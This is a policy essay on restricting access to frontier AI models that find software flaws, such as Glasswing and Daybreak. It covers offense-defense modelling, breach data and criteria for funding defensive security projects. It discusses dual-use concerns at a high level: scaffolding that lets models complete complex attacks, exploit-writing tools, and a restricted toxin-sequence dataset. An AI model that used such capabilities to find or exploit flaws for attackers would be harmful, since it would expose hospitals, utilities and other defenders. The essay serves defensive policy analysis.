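Giving defenders access to a restricted model would not be enough on its own. Shaun Ee and Jam Kraprayoon worked on the 2025 IAPS report on differential access. In *Beyond Glasswing* (2026), written two months after Project Glasswing began, they argue that a head start is useful but easily wasted, because somebody has to decide which defenders need help first, turn the model into tools that suit them, and get those tools into use. A water utility, for example, can't use a general-purpose model on its control systems as soon as it gets access. Its staff have to learn to supervise the tool and connect it without interrupting the water supply.

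One example of the work involved is a program at the US health research agency ARPA-H, which is spending more than $40 million on tools that find and patch flaws in hospital equipment. One team is building digital copies of whole hospitals to test the tools without putting patients at risk. Ee and Kraprayoon would extend this approach to water, ports and electricity, and send engineers to work alongside the operators.

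Cost is another barrier. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt write in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* that Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models. They also note that Glasswing covers commercial and open-source code but not software written specifically for government, which only the government can fix.

Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt warn that finding software flaws faster can leave some operators worse off. Hospitals and utilities run around the clock and can't install every patch, so each newly published flaw may give attackers another way in. For these operators, a head start may be most useful for finding some other protection, such as disconnecting a vulnerable machine from the internet.

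### When more investment helps attackers first

The model so far covers only what defenders do before parity. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when attackers and defenders both put more effort into finding flaws. It concludes that the extra effort helps attackers at first and defenders later.

Their model assumes that a system has *N* flaws. Attackers find *A* of them and defenders find *D*, each at random, and attackers can use only the flaws that defenders have missed. As long as neither side has found everything, the expected number of usable flaws is:

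*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

If a system has 100 flaws and each side finds 10, attackers can expect 9 usable flaws, because the two sides will rarely have found the same ones. If each side finds 50, attackers can expect 25. But if each finds 80, attackers can expect only 16, and if each finds all 100, they get none. Attackers have the most usable flaws when each side finds half, and fewer as both sides find more than that.

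Attackers gain an early advantage because their effort grows along with the defenders', so the advantage disappears if only defenders receive the investment. If attackers keep finding 10 flaws while defenders go from finding 10 to finding 50, the number of flaws attackers can use falls from 9 to 5. Restricting a tool to defenders can therefore keep them from going through the stage at which extra effort helps attackers, for as long as the restriction holds.

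At this stage, however, each discovery achieves little, because defenders have to find ten more flaws to take one away from attackers. Eric Rescorla made a similar argument earlier, which Garfinkel and Dafoe discuss. He thought attackers were unlikely to rediscover a flaw that a defender had found, so looking for flaws did little to protect anyone.

Parity ends the period in which only defenders benefit. The harm to them depends on how much they have done by then. The formula's estimate of that harm also depends on its assumption that defenders fix every flaw they find. The last column of the table instead multiplies *D* by 0.4, so that defenders fix only 40% of what they find.

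| Situation | Attackers find | Defenders find | Usable flaws if defenders fix all they find | Usable flaws if they fix 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new tool | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9.6 |
| Only defenders have it | 10 | 50 | 5 | 8 |
| Both get it at once | 50 | 50 | 25 | 40 |
| Attackers get it after a head start | 50 | 80 | 10 | 34 |
| Both find every flaw | 100 | 100 | 0 | 60 |

If defenders fix everything they find, the head start cuts the number of usable flaws from 25, the number at parity, to 10. If they fix only 40%, the number falls from 40 to 34, and the later stage, when extra effort on both sides favours defenders, never arrives. With equal effort *x* and a fraction *t* fixed, the number of usable flaws is *x*(1 − *tx*/*N*), which peaks at *x* = *N*/(2*t*). If *t* is below one half, the peak occurs at an *x* greater than *N*, so attackers keep gaining until both sides have found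 every flaw. In this model, discovery eventually favours defenders only if they fix more than half of what they find.

Garfinkel and Dafoe thought highly optimised tools might lead attackers and defenders to the same flaws more often than chance would, which would favour defenders. The duplicate reports of 2026 suggest that such tools do lead different people to the same flaws, although the people who filed those reports were on the same side.

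Other assumptions may favor defenders too much. The model assumes a fixed number of flaws, but developers keep adding new code and therefore new flaws. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) argues that any modern software in use always contains undiscovered flaws. If so, defenders can never find them all, though they could still find most of those within an attacker's reach. Garfinkel and Dafoe themselves expect defenders to gain a decisive advantage only if flaws are found faster than new ones are introduced.

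Whether AI will favor attackers or defenders overall is unsettled. Lohn collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace and nine that defenders do, and concluded that AI would strengthen some and weaken others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists investors among the people who have to judge whether a defensive AI project will improve security overall or shift the balance toward attackers.

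### Three conclusions about the same programs

Ee and Kraprayoon believe that restricting the tools gives defenders valuable time. They compare it to the lockdowns early in the COVID-19 pandemic, which gave countries time to develop and distribute vaccines. They also cite China as a warning, because it kept the virus out for about two years but did not vaccinate enough of its elderly population, and many people died when the restrictions ended.

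On a more pessimistic view, restriction gives defenders too little time. Open models caught up with Mythos within about five months, while most of the open-source flaws Anthropic reported still had no known patch after almost seven. Duplicate reports also suggest that other people can find many of the flaws without a restricted model. Lang wrote in support of another participant's advice to treat any flaw found with a language model as already public.

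Bagnall's partial answer is that language models make it easier to turn a patch into an exploit, so it still helps to have everyone release and install the fix together, even if the flaw is no secret.

The third conclusion is that restriction mainly protects large firms. Ee and Kraprayoon themselves note that Glasswing's first members were mostly large American companies. The June expansion added more operators of essential services, but they still have to install the fixes.

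These conclusions conflict less than they appear to, because each fits some defenders better than others. The values below are again invented.

| Defender | Coverage | Overlap | Timely repair | Flaws closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company fixing its own servers | 100% | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| Business with common software and automatic updates | 70% | 50% | 60% | 21% |
| Hospital with old, specialised equipment | 20% | 50% | 20% | 2% |

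A few months' head start matters a great deal for the cloud company but achieves almost nothing for the hospital, and doubling it would not help the hospital much if nobody is writing fixes for its equipment. The average across the three is about 23%, which may look respectable, but attackers choose their targets, as Lohn points out, and many would choose the hospital. The pessimists are therefore right about trailing-edge organisations, and a longer restriction alone is unlikely to change that.

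### What attack figures can and cannot tell a funder

Attacks through software flaws were already increasing before the restricted programs began. Verizon found that exploiting a vulnerability was the first step in 31% of breaches, up from 20% the year before. Vulnerabilities overtook stolen credentials as the most common way in for the first time in the history of its Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR). The incidents took place between November 2024 and October 2025, so the figures don't measure the effect of Glasswing, which started in April 2026. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) acknowledges that the data predate the latest frontier models.

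As a baseline, the data suggest that finding new flaws would prevent only a small share of attacks. Since 31% of breaches begin with a flaw, closing 12% of flaws would reduce total breaches by less than 4% (12% of 31%) if it prevented 12% of those breaches. The actual reduction would be smaller, because some intruders would find another way in.

Many attackers don't need new flaws. Verizon examined 991 flaws in CISA's catalogue that attackers had used in the past year. Attackers were exploiting nearly half of them almost every day, and about 80% of that group dated from before 2024, so defenders had already had about two years to install the fixes. Money for patching would help with these flaws, but another head start on discovery would not.

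AI mostly helped attackers use familiar techniques. Less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted malware that Verizon studied used techniques known to have been used at most once before. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reported that Verizon's researchers blamed the rise in exploitation more on defenders' growing inability to keep up with patching than on AI.

The figures for 2026 are harder to interpret. Reports of serious vulnerabilities reached a record in June, at about 1,500 according to The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs*. That number measures discovery, and it would have risen whether defenders were winning or losing. The August attack on print-management software is direct evidence of harm. It began four days after the flaws became public, and in Verizon's data, organisations leave most known exploited flaws open for longer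 than that. But one campaign isn't enough to tell whether attacks have become more common overall or whether restriction prevented others.

A trend in attacks would not show whether the head start helped defenders either. If break-ins rose after April 2026, the restricted programs might have failed, or they might have prevented an even larger rise. Better open models, the many published patches and better detection could also raise the count. If break-ins fell, the reason could be police action or a shift to stolen passwords. To separate these explanations, a researcher needs a comparison with similar organisations or software that did not get the head start.

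Glasswing allows an imperfect comparison. About 50 organisations had access from April, and about 150 more joined in June, so a researcher could compare attacks on software from the two groups between those dates. But Anthropic chose members because an attack on them would do great damage, so the early members may have been more attractive targets. Many of their fixes were to shared code, which would have protected the later group too. Attackers who found one group harder to break into could also have turned to the other. Each of these problems would distort the comparison, and two months is short compared with the time organisations take to patch.

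A provider with more qualified applicants than places could run a fairer test by choosing by lottery which to admit first, then comparing how many serious flaws each group fixed and how many intruders got in. The comparison would still not measure the benefits to outsiders who use the same code. The lottery would also make some qualified defenders wait, which is easier to justify if the provider lacks the staff to admit them all at once.

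## Applying access as a test for funding a defensive project

A funder usually has to choose between projects long before anyone can measure their effect on attacks. When it decides, it has a proposal, the terms of use, a draft contract and perhaps some test results. To apply the access criterion, it has to judge from those documents how well a limit on access is likely to hold.

### How funders choose now

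In August 2026, Anthropic launched the Defender Advantage Fund, which offers $35 million in Claude credits to organisations that help open-source maintainers secure their software. The fund is meant to support patching live flaws in widely used projects, automating scanning and patching in ways that other projects can copy, and making software resistant to whole classes of attack. Anthropic planned to start with a few large pilot grants to learn what worked.

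The announcement includes no test of who should be able to use the results. This is a little surprising, because Anthropic argued in the same announcement that the greatest risk comes from people who can prompt a model directly, and that the risk is much lower when people receive only a patch or an alert. Anthropic applied this reasoning to its products but not, at least publicly, to its grants. The second kind of work may even conflict with this reasoning, because if any project can copy a scanning method, attackers can too.

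OpenAI selects mainly by need. Its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) describes a $1 billion commitment to subsidised access, training and support, starting in the United States. The company gives priority to water systems, power grids, local governments, community banks, nonprofits, open-source maintainers and others with little money for security. Applicants fill in a short form, *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, describing what they protect and how credits would help them find, prioritise and fix vulnerabilities.

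Access is a condition on the recipient here, because a water utility that wins credits still has to pass Daybreak's checks. OpenAI also wants recipients to use the subsidy within six months. This deadline makes sense if defenders' head start is short, but it puts pressure on whoever does the checks to work quickly.

Anthropic's smaller program for American state and local governments also selects by type of applicant. According to SC Media's *Anthropic launches $15 million cyber defense program for state and local governments*, smaller bodies can apply for up to $100,000 in credits, and those that oversee power, water or transit may get more.

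Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, has inspired a group of funders with a very different view of access. Buterin (2025) argues in *d/acc* for speeding up technologies that favour defence and do not hand more power to central authorities. He wants tools that keep people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". When he discusses legal liability for AI, he lists closed source, identity checks and locking out large regions among the harmful side effects to avoid. Vetted-user programs rely on closed source and identity checks, and sometimes lock out large regions.

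According to *d/acc Market Map* (Owocki, 2026), Buterin's funds, Balvi and Kanro, have distributed more than $400 million for open-source biosecurity, pandemic prevention and cleaner indoor air. One recipient makes sensors that detect airborne pathogens. Such a sensor is almost no use to an attacker, so there is no reason to restrict it, and Buterin's approach and the access criterion would both favour open release.

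Kevin Owocki, who writes for the grants platform Gitcoin, has proposed assessing a defensive project on five things: the threat, the ratio of defence to offence, accessibility, the contribution to resilience, and evidence of past impact. On accessibility, Owocki (2026), in *d/acc Ecosystem*, gives credit to a tool that is open-source, affordable and usable by non-experts. The access criterion would count all three against a dual-use tool such as a program that writes exploits.

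Entrepreneur First, an investor that helps people start companies, ran a program on the same theme in London. *Introducing def/acc at EF* (Clifford, 2024) describes a 12-week stipend for founders, after which the firm could invest $125,000 for 8% of the company and another $125,000 that would convert into shares later. The program selected people and a theme, and most founders had no product at admission, so it could hardly have applied the access test then. It could have applied the test before investing. Clifford called better defensive technology "close to a free lunch", which fits a pathogen sensor much better than a tool for finding software flaws, which attackers can also use.

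Other investors choose by theme too. DNV, which invests in Juniper Ventures, describes it as dedicated to AI assurance. Thijs Povel of the investment firm Ventures.eu comes closer to an access test. In Help Net Security's *Where policy meets profit*, he says the firm evaluates dual-use companies on intended use, "end-user profile" and regulation. A profile of expected customers is a good start, but a funder also needs to know who else could get the product.

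None of these published criteria covers who could use a tool, who could revoke their access and what its outputs would reveal. The six questions below therefore come from evidence on how access limits work and fail, not from any funder's policy.

### Six questions for an applicant

| Question | Documents to request | Reject if | Rank lower if |
|---|---|---|---|
| What could an attacker do with the tool that public tools do not already allow? | Tests against the best public tools | Attackers would gain a lot and nobody could control the tool | The gain is moderate or untested |
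| Who can use it, and who decides? | Eligibility rules, approval and appeal procedures | Attackers would gain a lot and nobody checks users | The seller alone decides |
| Can the provider revoke access? | System design, rules on keys and copies | Attackers would gain a lot and users keep working copies | Shutting off a user is slow or untested |
| What do its outputs reveal? | Disclosure policy, sample outputs, storage plan | The project would publish unfixed flaws without warning maintainers | It would hold a large store of unfixed flaws |
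| How long will the advantage last? | Dated comparison with open models, delivery schedule | Never on this answer alone | Little time would remain once defenders could start |
| Which defenders does it leave out? | Prices, eligible countries, staffing and security requirements | It excludes the people it is supposed to protect | It misses small or poor organisations |

Most of the grounds for rejection require two bad answers together. A tool that would help attackers a lot can still be a good investment if the provider keeps it on its own servers, and an uncontrolled tool is acceptable if attackers already have something just as good. A funder should first reject the projects that fail, then rank the rest. If the funder added up points instead, a high score for coverage could offset the risk of a model file that anyone can copy.

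How much attackers appear to gain from a tool depends heavily on what the tester compares it with. A fair comparison would use a public model with good software around it, because a bare chatbot is too weak. The security company depthfirst reported finding 12 more flaws in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, with older models and about $1,000 of computing, roughly a tenth of what Anthropic had reported spending. It credited the software around the model. depthfirst sells that kind of software, but AISLE's tests support the same conclusion.

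The same finding can count against an applicant. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), the IAPS report on differential access, warns that extra training and tools can greatly raise a model's capability for a fraction of the cost of building it. It cites researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic who used scaffolding (software that organises a model's work) to get models through complex attacks that the models had previously failed. An applicant who wants to build scaffolding around a public model therefore can't cite the model's availability as proof that the project is harmless, because the scaffolding may be what attackers lack.

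Many small teams won't have test results to show. Rejecting them for this would favour companies that can afford testers, so the funder could make the evaluation the first thing the grant pays for.

A funder should count the advantage only from the day defenders can use the tool. If an open model is likely to catch up in six months, the funder takes two months to decide, and the project takes three to admit and train its users, defenders would have the advantage for only one month. A weaker tool that they could start using next week might be a better investment. If the open model would catch up before defenders could start, the project may still be worth funding, but there would be no reason to restrict it.

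The number of approved users is a poor measure of which defenders a project reaches. *Asymmetry by Design* points out that a threat-detection agent is more useful to a national emergency response team than to a lone vulnerability researcher. An applicant should be able to name the defenders who need its tool and explain what they would do with it. In *Open Defense Initiative*, depthfirst complains that frontier-level security has been reserved for "a handful of companies". That is a sales pitch, but a funder can check it against a program's prices and membership rules.

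### Four projects compared

The following proposals are invented, though each resembles something real. None deserves outright rejection, but if they competed for one budget, the service that delivers fixes to volunteers should probably come first.

**A hosted bug-finding model for approved firms.** A company asks for $2 million to offer 50 security firms a model that finds software flaws better than any open model. Attackers would gain a lot from it, so the funder needs good answers about how the company will control access. The company keeps the model on its own servers and can cut off any firm. The main risks are stolen accounts, the company's contractors and the firms' customers, whom the company never meets.

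A better version would let those customers receive results without prompting the model. Anthropic's partners are building products like this with Mythos 5. A customer uses an interface made for one task and might get a list of suggested patches, but cannot request an exploit. TNW (2026) called this distinction between receiving results and prompting the model "the whole design". OpenAI's partners have announced more than 35 products and services built on its Daybreak models, some of which may limit prompting less strictly.

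The funder should also ask why the company needs a grant. Security firms can pay for a tool that finds more flaws than their competitors' tools. The money would do more good paying for hospitals and water utilities to use the service, provided they have staff to install the fixes.

A small team wants $200,000 to maintain a free, open-source scanner that runs on public models, like the one AISLE published. The team couldn't restrict who downloads it or recall copies. But attackers can already assemble something similar, so this lack of control is not a reason to reject the proposal.

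Limiting access would make this project worse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the scanner is worth 6 to defenders and adds 1 to what attackers can already do, a margin of 5. If the funder insisted on approved users, attackers' gain might fall only to 0.5, because some would build their own version. Defenders' gain might fall to 2, because few volunteer maintainers would go through an identity check for a tool they run twice a year. The margin would drop to 1.5, not counting the cost of vetting. The team would also lose outsiders who improve the scanner for free.

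The scanner's biggest drawback is false alarms, which waste maintainers' time, so part of the grant should go to reducing them. The funder should also repeat the comparison with public tools before each major release. If the team later writes a component that turns flaws into exploits, it can hold back that component and leave the scanner open.

A nonprofit plans to run a restricted model, check what it finds, and send volunteer maintainers tested patches at a pace they have agreed to. No one outside the nonprofit would use the model. The project's weak point is its outputs, the reports it would store and the patches it would make public, so it needs secure storage and a plan for releasing fixes quickly. Even so, the money would fund patching, which is in short supply, since most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic has reported still have no known patch.

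The form of the funding matters a lot. The Defender Advantage Fund's credits pay only for a model's work, such as drafting a patch, and not for a volunteer's time to review it, though TNW saw the fund as aimed at the real bottleneck. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic also gave open-source security organisations $4 million in direct donations, about a ninth of the fund's face value. The Linux Foundation has announced $12.5 million in grants from several organisations for open-source security. Mark Ryland of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, said that projects need suitable tools and expertise as well as funding to handle AI-generated reports.

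A funder could tie payments to fixes, but a flat price per fix would encourage the nonprofit to patch trivial bugs. The funder would do better to count only flaws that the maintainers rate as serious, and to check later how many users have installed the fixes.

**A restricted dataset for DNA-order screening.** A research group wants to extend the collection of disguised toxin sequences that IBBIS controls. As with the existing collection, restricting access would hinder few defenders, and a leak would add little to what an expert could already do. The project therefore passes the test, even though only a contract stops an approved researcher from sharing the file.

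That answer would change if the group made the proteins in a laboratory and recorded which redesigned toxins still worked. Public tools can't supply that information, and a leaked copy would be useful to an attacker for years. The group should then keep the results on a protected server, where developers could test their screening software without copying the data. The grant would have to cover the server and its staff. Tech.eu's *UK government launches AI Biosecurity Lab to tackle emerging biological threats* (2026) describes a lab funded by the British government, OpenAI and Anthropic, which may face the same choice if its research produces data of this kind.

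### How limits weaken after the money is spent

A company with investors needs revenue, which puts it under pressure to accept any applicant who can pay. The need for revenue can also narrow access. Owocki's market map quotes Buterin's observation that avoiding central control "inherently frustrates many traditional business models". The team behind a free scanner may eventually move its best features into a paid version, which would shut out the small organisations that the funder wanted to help if they couldn't pay.

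Providers also widen eligibility for good reasons. *Asymmetry by Design* predicts that more defenders will gain access over time as existing flaws are fixed and defenders become more capable. When Anthropic brought Mythos 5 to more customers in August, it limited the added risk by giving them only the model's results. A funder should worry more if the list of users grows while the controls stay the same. It can require the provider to explain each expansion in writing and to repeat the tests of attackers' gain before expanding.

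An acquisition can suddenly change who makes these decisions. A buyer that takes over the whole company normally takes on its contracts. A buyer that acquires only the software may not be bound by the grant agreement, depending on the agreement's wording and which country's law applies. The new owner may also want the tool for a different purpose, such as selling attack services to governments.

No grant agreement can override a lawful government order, as defenders outside the United States learned in June 2026. A funder can at least ask what users would do immediately after losing access. For example, a hospital that depends on a hosted tool might keep a smaller open model ready for urgent work.

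### What contracts can enforce

| Remedy | Whom it binds | What it can enforce | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant conditions | The organisation that receives the money | Repayment, or no further funding | The organisation has spent the money, or sold the tool without the contract |
| Licence terms | Users who accepted them | Loss of the licence, damages | Thieves, anonymous users and people whom courts can't reach |
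| Staged payments | The organisation that receives the money | Agreed steps, until the last payment | Breaking the limit earns more than the remaining money |
| Outside audit | Nobody, unless a contract gives the findings consequences | Discovery of breaches | The auditor can't see the logs, or nobody acts on the report |

A funder should write conditions it can check, such as "no user receives the model weights" or "the provider cuts off a reported account within an hour", rather than "responsible use", which is too vague to enforce. The agreement should also require the company to get the funder's consent before transferring the tool, and require any buyer to accept the same limits.

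Staged payments give a funder influence that shrinks as the money is paid out. Suppose a funder pays $1 million in four equal parts. After the third payment, it can withhold only $250,000. If opening the tool to any paying customer would bring in $600,000 a year, the threat of losing that money won't stop the company. The funder could hold back a larger final payment or, if it is an investor, negotiate a veto over changes to access. An 8% stake would rarely be enough to block such a change by vote.

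When the funder also runs the model, credits work like a long series of small payments. Anthropic and OpenAI can stop a recipient's use at any time, which a charity that has sent a cheque can't do. Companies that give credits also keep much control over who receives them. Anthropic's rules for its AI for Science program reserve it sole discretion over who wins, and applicants agree to accept its decisions. But control over credits doesn't extend to what the recipient builds with them. If a grantee uses credits to write a scanner and publishes it, the funder can't withdraw the scanner by cancelling the credits.

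An outside auditor can check whether the provider follows its own rules, for example by reviewing a random sample of approved users. If 5% of approvals were mistakes that an auditor could recognise, a sample of 60 would include at least one about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95^60). If only 1% were mistakes, the chance would fall to about 45%. A clean sample is therefore good evidence that the provider isn't generally careless, but it could easily miss occasional bad approvals, and one of those can be enough for a leak. The auditor should also submit some false applications and measure how long the provider takes to close a test account.

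For a tool that would help attackers a lot, these remedies supplement technical control. The funder has much less to enforce if the provider never hands over the file.

### What the access criterion does not measure

The main objection to the access criterion is that a tool restricted to 50 firms can still advance the technology behind it, and this is true. The engineers who build the tool learn techniques they can publish or take to their next job. Its success shows competitors what is possible, and its revenue can pay for a stronger model. depthfirst says it builds on each advance by the frontier developers and can use their progress to train its own specialised security models. Attackers can do much the same with whatever becomes public.

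The criterion measures who can use a tool and its outputs, but not how much the project advances AI in general or AI hacking in particular. Suppose two projects are open to the same 50 firms on the same terms. One installs patches safely on old hospital equipment. The other trains a model to write better exploits so that the firms can test their patches. Both would score the same on vetting and revocation, but the second could improve the next generation of attack tools even if nobody leaked the model.

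A funder who worries about this should ask separately whether the work would help someone build a better attack tool even if the project's own tool were never released. If it would, that can be reason enough to reject the project, however well it controls who uses the tool. The funder should also consider whether a large developer would do the same work within a few months anyway, in which case a small grant would add little risk. That is hard to judge, and applicants have an incentive to say that a large developer would.

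The criterion also relies too heavily on the label "defender". According to OpenAI, the 2,000 organisations and workspaces approved for Daybreak include defence and law-enforcement organisations. Some such agencies both protect networks and break into them. OpenAI limits Daybreak to authorised defensive work, but what its users learn may also help them break into networks. A tool restricted to such users could do well on every question about access and still increase someone's ability to attack.

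Buterin's objection goes further, because he thinks central authorities are often a source of risk themselves. A funder who agrees with him will see a small list of approved users as a danger even if nobody on it ever leaks anything. That funder can use the six questions to find out who controls the list, but not to decide whether anyone should have that much control.
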